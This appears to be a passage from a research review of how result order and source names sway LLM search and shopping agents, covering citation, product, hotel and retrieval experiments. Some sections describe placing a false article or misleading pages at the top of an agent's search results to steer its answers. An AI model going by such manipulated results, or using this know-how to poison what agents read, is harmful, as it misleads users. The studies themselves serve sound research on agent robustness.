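| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% | 50.7% | 47.6% | 0.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 50.6% | 48.6% | 0.6 points | 1.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.3% | 52.1% | 48.4% | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |

Dai and colleagues conclude that the outlet's name is the main cause and that swapping names almost fully reverses the preference. That fits the results for Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen models. But GPT-4o still cited the left-leaning article more often even when it carried a right-leaning outlet's name, and the text contributed more than the name did. For GPT-4o-mini, the name and the text contributed similar amounts.

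The text effects are uncertain. The published margins of error reflect variation between repeated runs of the same questions, not variation between questions. If each model always cited the same article for a given question, the choice of questions alone would add a margin of up to about 2.7 points either way. Only GPT-4o's text advantage is larger than that, and only slightly. The effect of swapping names is probably more reliable because the articles and questions stay the same.

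The wording of the question had a much larger effect than the outlet names. The researchers wrote additional questions based on only one of the two articles. For Qwen2.5-14B, the left-leaning article's share was 64% when the question came from that article and 39% when it came from the right-leaning one, a difference of 25 points. Swapping the outlet names made a difference of 7 points. Names could therefore plausibly dominate only when both articles fit the question about equally well.

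Dai and colleagues also tested six retrieval methods on the same articles. The most lopsided method ranked the left-leaning article first 48.6% of the time, so a search engine built on any of the six would not by itself have produced the models' preference. Telling the models to avoid bias usually strengthened that preference, much as Khan and colleagues found.

Both teams found that outlets' names affected the models' choices and that the models tended to favour left-leaning outlets. The effect sizes are harder to compare, because a model acting as an editor has reason to consider an outlet's reputation, whereas a model answering a factual question could cite either article. It would be premature to conclude that AI search has a strong political bias towards certain outlets, because the largest preference in the citation test was about 5 points from an even split and all the models in both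 studies have since been superseded.

### The same tests with only one order

These studies of source names mainly report results averaged across orders, so any example of how a single order could have changed their conclusions has to use hypothetical position effects.

The political citation result is the most sensitive to article order. Suppose an article's share of Qwen2.5-14B's citations rises by 10 percentage points when it comes first and falls by 10 when it comes second. If the left-leaning article always came first, its share would be 65% and the index would be about 31, nearly three times the published figure. If it always came second, its share would be 45%, and the researchers would have reported a preference for right-leaning news. For Qwen2.5-7B, a position effect of 2.5 points would cancel its preference for left-leaning news.

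Using a single order in the AllSides editor test would lead to a different mistake. Suppose a model with no political preference chooses the first article half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. If the left-leaning article always came first, the model would choose it half the time even with the names hidden, and the researchers would probably conclude that it preferred left-leaning writing. Comparing hidden names with visible or swapped ones would still reveal an effect of the names, because the order would be the same in each condition. But if the model always chose the first article, the names would appear to have no effect.

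Schuster and colleagues are partly protected against this because they compare each result with the result for the same tables in the same order without names. In the earlier example of a biased model, the registry would gain 6 points in one order and 15 in the other. Both gains have the right sign, but neither matches the average of 11. Without the comparison, the model's preference for the registry would appear to be 96% in one order and 25% in the other.

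Using both orders prevents these errors, but the published index still doesn't show how often order decided the citation. If order alone decided 80% of Qwen2.5-14B's citations, those would split evenly between left-leaning and right-leaning articles, and the remaining 20% would have to favour the left-leaning article by about 77 to 23 to produce the published index. A slight preference spread across all the questions would produce the same index. Reporting the flip rate too would help distinguish these cases.

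## Experiments that shuffle whole result lists

Researchers who compare two competing sources choose the pages themselves, but an agent looking for a vacuum cleaner or a research paper has to use whatever its search returns, often nine or ten results that differ in price, detail and quality. Song and colleagues shuffled such lists to test whether agents favour certain websites. Two further experiments, one with products and one with hotels, randomised position together with prices and ratings to measure the effect of position directly.

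### Live results in every rotation

Song and colleagues gave 12 models 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for research papers. For each request, the model wrote a query, received up to ten live results (8.8 on average) and selected every result it thought worth showing the user. It could search again if nothing was suitable, but it couldn't open pages, so it had to judge from the titles, extracts and web addresses.

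The researchers saved the final list from each search and showed it to the same model in every cyclic rotation. The request, the query and the agent's earlier reasoning stayed the same.

Comparing two websites fairly requires results that suit the request equally well. A separate model checked each result against each of the user's requirements, with the website's name and address hidden. It agreed with human reviewers on 85% to 89% of these judgements, about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. Two results from different websites formed a matched pair if they met exactly the same requirements.

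Suppose the dog owner asks for a cordless vacuum under $200 with a pet-hair brush. The search returns listings from Amazon, Walmart and eBay. The first two meet both requirements, but the eBay listing doesn't mention a brush, so only Amazon and Walmart form a matched pair. The agent then sees the list in three orders:

| Run | First | Second | Third | Agent selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amazon | Walmart | eBay | Amazon |
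| 2 | Walmart | eBay | Amazon | Walmart |
| 3 | eBay | Amazon | Walmart | Amazon |

Song and colleagues compare the Amazon and Walmart listings at the same position, using different runs. In first position, the agent selected both Amazon (run 1) and Walmart (run 2), which counts as a tie. In second position, it selected Amazon (run 3) but not Walmart (run 1), so Amazon wins. In third position, it selected neither, which is another tie. Amazon's one win and two ties can't be due to better positions, even if the search engine itself always listed Amazon first.

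But rotating the list does not fully separate an agent's preferences from the effect of position. Amazon comes before Walmart in two of the three runs, and an agent with no preference between the shops would have made the same choices if it took the first suitable listing. In general, a result that starts *d* places above another stays ahead of it in *k* − *d* of the *k* rotations. Averaged over all pairs in a list of ten, the result the search engine ranked higher stays ahead 63% of the time.

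If the search engine tends to put Amazon just above Walmart, some of the effect of that ranking could look like a preference for Amazon. The error is probably modest, since the agents could select both listings and were told to pick everything suitable. To remove it, an experimenter would also have to show each list in reverse.

### From comparisons to a preference score

The simplest score for a website (its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons) depends on which websites it is compared with. A shop whose listings mostly appear beside Reddit threads, which agents rarely select when shopping, would score well even if it weren't popular with agents.

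The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate chess players and sports teams, corrects for this by estimating a strength for every website at once. A win over a strong opponent raises a website's strength more than a win over a weak one. Song and colleagues use a version that allows ties. If two websites have strengths *A* and *B*, the chances of the three outcomes are in the proportions

only the first selected : only the second selected : tie = *A* : *B* : ν√(*AB*)

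where ν is larger the more often ties occur. The scale is set so that the average website has a strength of 1. The preference score of a website with strength *A* is its expected lead over that average website:

score = (*A* − 1) / (*A* + 1 + ν√*A*)

If a website has a strength of 4 and a ν of 5, the proportions are 4 : 1 : 10, so the agent selects only this website's item in 27% of comparisons, only the average website's item in 7%, and both or neither in 67%. The score is 3/15, or +20 percentage points. With a ν of 20, the same strength would give a score of about 7 points. A small score can therefore mean that the model has a weak preference or that its comparisons usually end in ties.

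One number per website is also only a rough summary. The researchers compared the actual results between pairs of websites with those the fitted strengths predicted, and the correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.76 across models and kinds of request. Some websites evidently do better against certain rivals than their overall strength suggests.

They call a website preferred if its strength is significantly above average, dispreferred if it is significantly below, and neutral otherwise. "Neutral" includes websites with too little data to tell.

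### Websites that agents favour and avoid

The main results cover the four most frequent websites for each kind of request, which makes 12 websites and 144 combinations of model and website. In 110 of these, the model significantly preferred or avoided the website. The median score was +15 points for preferred websites and −18 for dispreferred ones. The models also largely agreed with each other:

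| Website | Type of request | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Products | +11 | +25 |
| Amazon | Products | −6 | +27 |
| Booking.com | Hotels | +6 | +21 |
| Expedia | Hotels | −21 | −3 |
| Facebook | Hotels | −52 | −19 |
| arXiv (a free archive of research papers) | Papers | +16 | +34 |
| Medium (a blogging site) | Papers | −26 | −5 |

The share of 110 in 144 is much higher than the share among all websites. The counts in the appendix add up to about 8,700 combinations with enough data for a rating, and only 15% of those show a significant preference or aversion. Much of this difference probably comes from the amount of data, since a small preference is easier to detect for Amazon than for a shop that appears in a few dozen lists.

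Song and colleagues then tested whether the agent would select a worse result from a preferred website over a better one from elsewhere. They used pairs in which one result met every requirement the other met plus one more, and counted only comparisons in which the agent selected one of the two. The agent selected the worse result a median of 68% of the time when it came from a preferred website and the better one came from a dispreferred website. The figure was 19% when both websites were neutral and 2% when the preferred and dispreferred websites were swapped.

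These figures probably overstate the influence of the website. Song and colleagues used the same runs to decide which websites were preferred and to count how often those websites' results beat better ones. If an appealing Walmart listing won most of its comparisons, it would help make Walmart a preferred website and also add to Walmart's count of wins over listings that met more requirements. Rating the websites on half the requests and counting wins on the other half would avoid this.

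Results that meet the same requirements can also differ in other ways. A Facebook post and a hotel's booking page may both mention a pool, but the booking page is more useful to someone who wants a room. An agent that ignored source names would therefore still appear to avoid Facebook.

### Hiding and swapping the names

The hiding and swapping tests described earlier show how much of the preference came from the names. Across 11 of the models, showing the original results instead of versions with hidden names raised the scores of preferred websites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of dispreferred ones by 5.9. In nine of the 11, restoring only the web addresses accounted for more than 80% of the increase in the gap between the two groups.

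Luck can't explain that last result. The researchers had picked out the preferred websites from the original runs, so some scores were probably high by chance and would have fallen in any new set of runs. But the runs with only the addresses restored were new too, and they recovered most of the gap.

In the swap test, the model had to choose between two matched results, one from a preferred website and one from a dispreferred website. It was given each pair in both orders with the real addresses, and again in both orders with the addresses swapped.

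Models chose a product text more often when it appeared under the preferred address, with differences ranging from 19 percentage points (GPT-5.4-nano) to 65 (Llama-4-Maverick). The differences were smaller for papers (9 to 21 points) and hotels (3 to 24 points). Three of the hotel results were not statistically significant, including one for Gemini 3.7 Flash that was based on only 15 pairs.

This test used both orders equally, so it avoids the problem with relative order that the rotations have. It is also better evidence that names matter, although it shows only two results at a time.

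Some of the agents' reasoning suggests why names influence shopping so much. When a request set a price limit and the listings didn't mention a price, one agent picked the Walmart listing "due to typical Walmart pricing". To test this, the researchers added the same suitable price to both products. Five models then chose the preferred shop's product 3 to 28 percentage points less often. So part of the preference is a guess, possibly a sensible one, about missing facts.

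Telling the models that the shop's web address had no relation to the price barely changed their preference, but telling them that the shop they liked less was usually cheap reduced it by 7 to 23 points.

### Training a model to prefer a source

An agent could learn such a preference if one website's results were usually better during its training. Among websites that appeared often, those whose results met more requirements on average tended to have higher preference scores, even though the scores come from matched pairs.

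Song and colleagues tested this explanation with direct preference optimisation, a training method that shows a model two responses and makes the better one more likely. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products, where one product met exactly one more requirement than the other. Each product carried the name of one of two invented websites, such as Kelto and Varnis. The better product came from Kelto in 50%, 80% or 20% of the pairs, depending on the training version.

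The models then chose between products that met the same requirements. Averaged over three pairs of invented names, they selected the equivalent of Kelto about this often:

| Share of better products from that website in training | Selection rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 49–51% |
| 80% | 70–75% |
| 20% | 25–29% |

Although the reward never depended on the website and the models could have learned to look only at the requirements, they used the website's name as a shortcut. The same method also removed an existing preference for Amazon. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 54% to 63% of matched pairs. After balanced training, they chose it in 50% to 52%.

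This shows that a preference can arise this way, but commercial models could have acquired theirs from their training data differently. The experiment also suggests how a model might come to trust search rank. If the better result came first in 80% of the training pairs, the model could learn to prefer the first position, just as it learned to prefer Kelto. Song and colleagues ruled this out in their own training by showing every pair in both orders. An experiment could test this idea by keeping the names balanced and putting the better product first more often.

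### A limit on the position effect

Song and colleagues control for position but do not report the size of its effect in the paper or its appendices. Averaging the selection rate at each position over all their rotated lists would show it.

One of their published figures limits how often the model's choice could have changed with the order. The price experiment started from pairs with one product from a preferred shop and one from a dispreferred shop, shown in both orders with their real addresses. The preferred shop gets one of the two selections if the model's choice changes with the order, and both or neither if the choice stays the same. If the choice changes in a share *f* of the pairs, the preferred shop's selection rate is at most 1 − *f*/2, so *f* is at most twice the rate at which the model chose the other shop.

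| Model | Chose the preferred shop's product | Largest possible share of pairs decided by order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 62% |

Order made little difference for the first two models in this test, because the shop's name and listing nearly always determined the choice. For GPT-5.4-nano, the limit is too loose to be informative. The limit also applies only to pairs in which the model strongly favoured one shop. The model would have a weaker preference between listings from two equally popular shops, so order could decide many more of those choices.

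### Products on a mock shopping page

The conditional logit for lists of eight products, described earlier, comes from a shopping experiment designed to measure the effect of position as well as other factors. The agents saw a screenshot of a mock online shop with two rows of four products and had to buy one of them. The experimenters randomised each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored". Each of the three main models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, made nearly 4,000 choices.

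Position strongly affected which products the models chose. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one typical product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the second or third column of the top row. Moving it to the top left corner, where a person would start reading, raised that rate by only about half as much. If a product moved from the second row to the first, its seller could roughly double the price without Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 choosing it less often. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the price by only about 17%.

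These prices can be converted back into odds. For Claude Sonnet 4, multiplying a product's price by *m* divides its odds against any rival by *m* to the power of 1.62. Doubling the price therefore divides the odds by about 3, so moving up a row, which offsets that doubling, must multiply them by about 3. Moving up a row has almost the same effect for GPT-4.1, and multiplies the odds by about 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

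The best positions differed between companies' models and between versions of the same company's model. A shop that arranged its page to suit one version could find that a different position worked best with the next.

The way models process images might make them favour certain positions in a screenshot, so the experimenters repeated the test with a plain text list in ranked order. The position effect persisted. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product on the list, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Reliance on rank could explain a preference for the first product, but it doesn't easily explain a preference for the third. Instructing the models to ignore position didn't reduce the effect much with either the screenshot or the list.

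In a simpler test, one product was clearly the best because all eight listings were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Any wrong choice must then be due to position or chance, and an agent choosing at random would be wrong 87.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was wrong in 64% of trials, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 21% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.5%. But when the only difference was that one listing had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7, choosing wrongly in 29% of trials compared with 7%.

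Position can have almost no effect on a newer model's choice when the model detects a clear advantage, but a large effect when it has to trade off price against ratings and reviews. This fits the evidence that order matters most between close options, though the experiment didn't sort the choices by how close the options were.

A listing's text had a less consistent effect. When another model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agent, that product's market share rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, but three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference. The experimenters used the same shuffled positions before and after each rewrite, so position can't account for the gains.

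### Five hotels in random order

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, found a much smaller position effect in most models. They asked 12 models to recommend one of five invented hotels. Short text descriptions gave each hotel's price, guest rating and number of reviews, and could also show that it belonged to a chain or had an environmental certificate. The researchers assigned these features and the order of the hotels at random. The main test was designed to have 3,024 choices per model. (Two of the three authors work for a travel company, which also provided the computing resources.)

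The table gives the pooled results. The second row follows from the first, because the five shares must add up to 100%.

| Position | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from first, in percentage points | – | −2.1 | −2.4 | −3.6 | −3.7 |
| Share of recommendations | 22.3% | 20.3% | 20.0% | 18.8% | 18.7% |

In contrast, raising a hotel's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased its chance of being recommended by 31.6 percentage points, and raising its price from $129 to $249 reduced that chance by 30.0 points. Being listed first helped a hotel about as much as cutting its price by $12 a night, or 6% of the middle price of $189. At most 0.7% of the models' explanations for their choices mentioned a hotel's place in the list.

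One model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, appears to account for most of the pooled advantage of coming first. Coming first raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by that model by about 26 percentage points, which implies that it recommended the first hotel about 41% of the time and each of the others about 15%. The pooled advantage, averaged over the four lower positions, is 2.9 points. If each model contributed equally to the pooled data, Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for 2.2 of those points, and the average advantage for the other 11 models was below 1 point.

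An effect that small would be hard to find in any one model. According to Baig and colleagues, the main test could reliably detect a first-place advantage of about 2.9 points or more, so their description of most of the models as "nearly position-neutral" does not rule out a small effect.

They also tried to separate the effect of a hotel's place in the list from the effect of the letter beside it. In a side test with 297 lists per model, they labelled the hotels A to E, assigning the letters independently of position. They planned to measure the probability the model gave each letter before it answered, which would show a preference for the letter A wherever it was on the list. But none of the models returned usable probabilities, so they couldn't make the calculation.

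The models' actual answers could in principle have been used instead, because the letters didn't follow the order. But with 297 lists, a first-place advantage in a single model would have to be roughly 8 points to show up reliably, so the answers would be enough to study Gemini 2.0 Flash but probably no other model.

The failure doesn't affect the main result. In the main test, the hotels had names rather than letters and the models answered with a name, so a preference for the letter A can't explain the advantage of coming first.

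The hotel names also had a small effect. Baig and colleagues chose 40 names meant to be neutral, such as Hotel Arden and Hotel Calloway, but a statistical test showed that the models didn't treat them all alike. Assigning the names at random kept this from distorting the other results. Experimenters who replace real publishers with invented ones should also assign the names at random, since some invented names may be more appealing than others.

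It isn't clear why position mattered so much more in the mock shop. The hotel test had five options instead of eight, used text instead of a screenshot and included several newer models. The shop's text-only version suggests that the screenshot isn't the whole explanation. Repeating both tests with the same models would show whether the models in the hotel test are less sensitive to position or choosing between five short descriptions is easier.

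### Choosing a product and citing a source

An agent choosing a product and an AI search system choosing a citation both pick from a list of short texts, and a familiar name or a high position can influence either choice. Song and colleagues' searches for papers come closest to citation, because the agent decides which sources to show the user. But the agent only selects sources from the list and doesn't write an answer that those sources have to support.

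That difference matters when a claim limits which pages the system can cite. If the answer states that the Marlow 3's battery lasts 25 minutes, the system can properly cite only pages that give this figure. A shopping agent has no such constraint and can accept a higher price for a better rating. When the agent can buy only one product, its choice also excludes the others, whereas an answer can cite all three reviews.

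Position may well matter more for citations than for products. Two hotels nearly always differ in something the traveller cares about, but two reviews that give the same battery life can be equally good sources for that fact. In the Sprinklr study's position test, where the texts were probably identical or nearly so, the first one was chosen almost every time. If position does matter more for citations, the hotel audit's average of about 3 points would be a poor guide to how often order decides a citation.

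A shop's name may be a clue to its prices, while a publisher's name may be a clue to its accuracy. Giving the models the missing price weakened their preference for certain shops, but there is no equally simple way to tell them how accurate a publisher is. A model that can't check a claim might therefore rely on the publisher's name even more than a shopping agent relies on the shop's name.

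## Experiments in which the agent chooses what to open

In the experiments so far, models either received all their evidence at once or chose from a list without opening anything. Many agents first see only titles and snippets, then decide which pages to read in full and when to stop. The order of the results can influence both decisions, as well as what the agent concludes after reading.

### Opening, stopping and believing

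Suppose the dog owner asks whether the Marlow 3 has a washable filter. The magazine wrongly says it does, and the laboratory says it doesn't. The agent sees the title and snippet of each source, with the magazine listed first.

The order of the results can affect which ones the agent opens, since it may open the magazine's review only because it is at the top. It can affect when the search stops, because an agent that has just read a clear answer in the magazine has little reason to open anything else. It can also affect which evidence the agent believes, since an agent that opens both reviews may favour the one it saw first.

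A short formula separates errors that occur without the right page from errors that occur despite it:

*P*(wrong answer) = (1 − *o*) × *u* + *o* × *v*

Here *o* is the chance that the agent opens the laboratory's review, *u* is the chance of a wrong answer if it doesn't, and *v* is the chance of a wrong answer if it does. Suppose an agent opens the laboratory's review in 40% of runs when the magazine is first, and that *u* is 90% and *v* is 10%. The agent is then wrong in 58% of runs. If putting the laboratory first raises *o* to 90% and changes nothing else, the agent is wrong in 18% of runs.

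A second agent might open both reviews every time and still be wrong in 58% of runs when the magazine is listed first and 18% when the laboratory is. The answers alone can't distinguish the two agents, but making them open more pages would help only the first agent.

Researchers studying human searchers needed eye trackers to find out what people looked at before clicking. An agent's software can record every page the agent opens, but that record doesn't show how much the agent relied on the snippets.

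An agent that opens pages also sees each source it opens twice, first as a snippet and then as full text. The results list determines the snippet's position, but the full text's position depends on when the agent opens the page. If it opens the laboratory's review and then the magazine's, the magazine's full text comes last even though its snippet came first.

### Swapping a right and a wrong document

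In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested how order affects agents that search and open documents. They created 200 small collections of documents about invented people and events, so that models couldn't answer from memory. For example, one question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Its collection has three documents that name Ines Ashdown (the right answer), two that name Maren Morrow, and 15 that are irrelevant.

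The agent can search or open a document in full. Each search returns up to three results with titles and nine-word snippets. The agent has three calls, so it can, for example, search once and open two documents. The first page of results always contains one document supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one irrelevant document. The experimenters swapped the positions of the right-answer and wrong-answer documents and left everything else on the page the same.

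In a second version, the model couldn't search. It received all five relevant documents in full, with either a right or a wrong one first. The table shows how much more often each model gave the wrong name when a wrong document came first.

| Model | Increase when searching (points) | Increase with all evidence supplied (points) | Declined to choose when searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |
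| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 27% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

Xiao and Yu detected an effect of order in nine of the ten searching agents. The exception was Fable 5, because it often returned no answer. When they supplied all the evidence, they detected an effect only in Qwen3-Next. The results for the other nine were precise enough to rule out a change of more than 5 points in either direction.

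A small increase doesn't always mean that order had little influence, because the measure counts declining to choose as avoiding the wrong answer. GLM-5 usually declined, but when it answered, order almost completely determined which name it gave. The published rates imply that with the wrong document first, it answered in only 17 of 198 trials and gave the wrong name in at least 15 of them. With the right document first, it answered in 27 trials and gave the wrong name in at most one.

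### Why the two versions are not directly comparable

Xiao and Yu say that the comparison concerns the whole setting rather than any one part of it. The versions differ in several ways, and one of those differences could explain most of the result, so the comparison doesn't establish that searching itself makes models sensitive to order.

An agent that searches once and opens the top two documents has one source for each name and almost no basis for choosing between them. The wording helps little, since Claude Haiku 4.5 could tell the right text from the wrong one in only 59% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. The agent would have to search again to discover that more documents support Ashdown, which would leave one call for opening a document. It can therefore reasonably decline to choose, and if it names the first candidate, it is breaking a tie.

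A model that receives all five documents can see that three support Ashdown and two support Morrow. GLM-5 never gave the wrong name in 400 trials of this kind, and GPT-5.6 Luna gave it twice. When a model gives the wrong name this rarely, order can't make much difference to how often it does so.

Order might still have affected whether the models answered. Luna gave the right name in 125 of 200 trials when a wrong document came first and in 141 of 200 when a right one came first. It declined to answer in nearly all the others. The gap could be due to chance, but even if it were real, it would not show up in the measure of wrong answers.

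The version without search also gave the model full texts instead of snippets, so the model didn't have to use calls to open documents. The four documents after the first were shuffled separately for each order, so the orders differed in more than the first position. A closer comparison would give the model only the two competing documents from the first page, in full and in both orders.

The Sprinklr study gave models two sources directly and found a strong position effect, so models can be very sensitive to order even when they don't search. In the new experiment, the tie between the two documents may matter more than the agent's having to search for them.

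### Right documents left unopened or not believed

The record of what each agent opened shows that Opus 5 and MiniMax M2.5 went wrong at different stages. These figures cover the trials with the wrong document first:

| | Claude Opus 5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the document with the right answer | 58 of 200 trials | 181 of 200 trials |
| Wrong answers after opening it | 0% | 66% |
| Wrong answers without opening it | 43% | 100% |

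Opus 5 never gave the wrong name after opening the right document. It left that document unopened in 142 trials and gave the wrong name in 61 of them, so its overall rate of wrong answers was 30.5%. It often avoided the error without opening the document, perhaps because the snippets frequently included the candidate's first name.

MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document nine times out of ten but still usually gave the wrong name. Its overall rate of wrong names was about 69%, compared with about 3% when the right document came first. If it had opened the right document in every trial, and its error rate after opening it had stayed the same, it would still have been wrong 66% of the time. Order therefore mainly affected which of two opened documents it relied on.

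Among the other models, GPT-5.6 Sol resembled MiniMax, giving the wrong name in 69% of the trials in which it opened the right document. Haiku 4.5 resembled Opus. It gave the wrong name in 12% of the trials in which it opened the right document and in all of the trials in which it didn't, though there were only 24 of those.

These comparisons don't show that opening the document would have corrected Opus. Opus chose when to open it, and may have done so mainly in trials where it was already less likely to accept the first answer. To test this, an experimenter could open both documents for Opus in a randomly chosen half of the trials and compare its answers with those in the other half.

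A related experiment suggests that opening more documents helps only some agents. In that experiment, the user proposed a wrong answer, and the agent received an extra instruction to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis.

| Model | Change in how often it opened contrary evidence (points) | Change in correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 |
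| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 |

Qwen3-Next opened more contrary evidence and became more accurate, while GLM-5 improved without opening much more. MiniMax opened more but became less accurate. The errors began with the user's suggestion rather than the order of results, so the figures may not apply to reordering experiments, but MiniMax's result fits its tendency to read the right document and reject it.

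### How well the order effect holds up

Xiao and Yu checked whether the balance of evidence mattered by putting one, two or three wrong documents in each collection, along with three right ones. The first page still had one right and one wrong document. In every model, wrong answers remained more common when the wrong document came first.

They also checked how they counted wrong answers. An answer counted as wrong if a grader marked it incorrect and it contained the wrong candidate's full name, so it could count even when the model preferred someone else. They examined 155 answers, most chosen because they had counted as wrong or seemed likely to expose counting mistakes, and found 20 that they had counted incorrectly. Correcting these lowered Opus's increase from 26.0 to 23.0 points, and the number of trials in which it erred without opening the right document from 61 to 53 of 142. Because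 the researchers targeted likely mistakes, the audit doesn't show how common counting mistakes are among the answers they didn't examine.

Fable 5 returned no answer in 74 of 400 trials, so its increase could be anywhere from −8.5 to +28.5 points, depending on what the missing answers would have been. The other models had few or no missing answers.

The size of the effect is less reliable than its direction. Two earlier versions of the experiment also found an increase in every model, but the figures varied considerably:

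| Model | First version | Second version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.0 | 36.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.0 | 28.0 | 45.5 |
| GLM-5 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 7.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 66.0 |

In the first version, agents could exceed the limit of three calls by making several at once. Both earlier versions inserted a document at the top instead of swapping two documents, and in the second version this changed which documents were on the first page in 125 of the 200 collections. The differences between columns therefore have more than one cause. But a model's score clearly depends on the tools and limits it works with, so the 26 points are not a fixed property of Opus 5.

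The documents were also much simpler than web pages, at about 17 or 18 words each. A real review gives reasons, measurements and dates that could help an agent choose between conflicting claims. It also takes longer to read, which could make an agent less likely to open a second one.

### When early results keep an agent on the wrong path

An agent may base its next query on what it has already found, so early results can influence the rest of the search. Xiao and Yu studied this with questions that required four linked documents. They gave each agent a record of ten unproductive earlier steps, then checked whether it switched to a productive line of search. They compared this with a record of ten equally long steps about irrelevant documents.

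Qwen3-Next found the productive line in 87% of trials after the irrelevant record but only 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models also changed direction less often after the dead end, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, while MiniMax M2.5 showed no difference. The two records were about equally long, so length can't explain the gap. The content of the earlier results must have affected what the agents did next.

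In an exploratory version, agents did the early work themselves. Their first five searches returned results that favoured the dead end, and later searches worked normally. Opus 5 reached a normal search in 99.5% of trials, Sonnet 4.6 in 21.5% and Qwen3-Next in 12.5%. Qwen3-Next nearly always found the productive line in the 25 trials where it reached a normal search.

Qwen3-Next usually missed the better results because it did not make a sixth search. But the agents had only 12 calls for searching and opening combined, so some may have run out of calls rather than chosen to stop. The experiment also had no version in which the first five searches worked normally. It shows how ending a search early could preserve an error, but it does not measure how often bad early results cause one.

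### One false article at the top

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) gave agents much more freedom to search. Its four imitation webs contained 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The agents could use their tools for up to 100 rounds, and each search returned ten results. The researchers asked 587 questions, each ten times under each condition.

In one condition, the search worked normally. In the other, the researchers added a false article at the top of the first search's results. The correct evidence remained available, usually in several independent articles.

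| Model | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with the false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost nothing correctly in either condition. All six models are now well behind the best available, so their scores are a poor guide to how current systems would perform.

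GPT-5 made about as many calls with the false article (6.61 on average) as with ordinary results (6.45). If the false article had usually caused GPT-5 to stop early, the average should have fallen, unless other runs became long enough to offset this.

The agents made errors at different stages. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, opened the false article and answered with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including correct ones, and still repeated the false claim. Making an agent read more would address the first kind of error but not necessarily the second.

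To check that the questions were answerable, Shah and Ozgur gave people 50 of them and the same search tools. They report 98% correct with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. One graded answer to each of 50 questions could give 92% or 94%, but not 93%, so the description must leave something out. If the same person answered a question in both conditions, they could have remembered their earlier answer. The check still suggests that people could find the correct evidence, and the researchers use it only to show that.

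The experimenters added a false article and put it first in the list, but they never tested the same article further down. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the fall in GPT-5's accuracy was due to the article's rank.

Suppose the researchers had added the article in tenth place and GPT-5's accuracy had been 25%. Adding the article would then account for 40.1 of the 46.9 points lost, and moving it to the top would account for the other 6.8. If accuracy had been 60%, adding the article would account for 5.1 points and moving it to the top for 41.8. The published figures are compatible with either result.

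Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that the agents relied too heavily on the top result, but they leave tests of other ranks to later work. Their experiment does show that one false article at the top can do great damage. They call this a lower bound on the agents' vulnerability, which is reasonable if an attacker could add more articles. But a single article might well do the most damage in first place.

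### Misleading pages at the top, middle and bottom

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash for recommendations on 44 tasks about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Lists of up to ten search results included three misleading pages that supported the same recommendation. The researchers placed these pages at the top, middle or bottom of the list and recorded how often the agent endorsed the recommendation. They repeated the test with a second set of pages.

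| | Top | Middle | Bottom | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of pages | 77.3% | 63.6% | 76.7% | 0.27 |
| Second set of pages | 69.0% | 64.3% | 65.1% | 0.89 |

Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of rank and concluded that position doesn't drive the agent's errors. But the samples are small. The percentages correspond to 34 of 44, 28 of 44 and 33 of 43 cases for the first set, and 29 of 42, 27 of 42 and 28 of 43 for the second. Recalculating the tests from these counts gives the published *p*-values.

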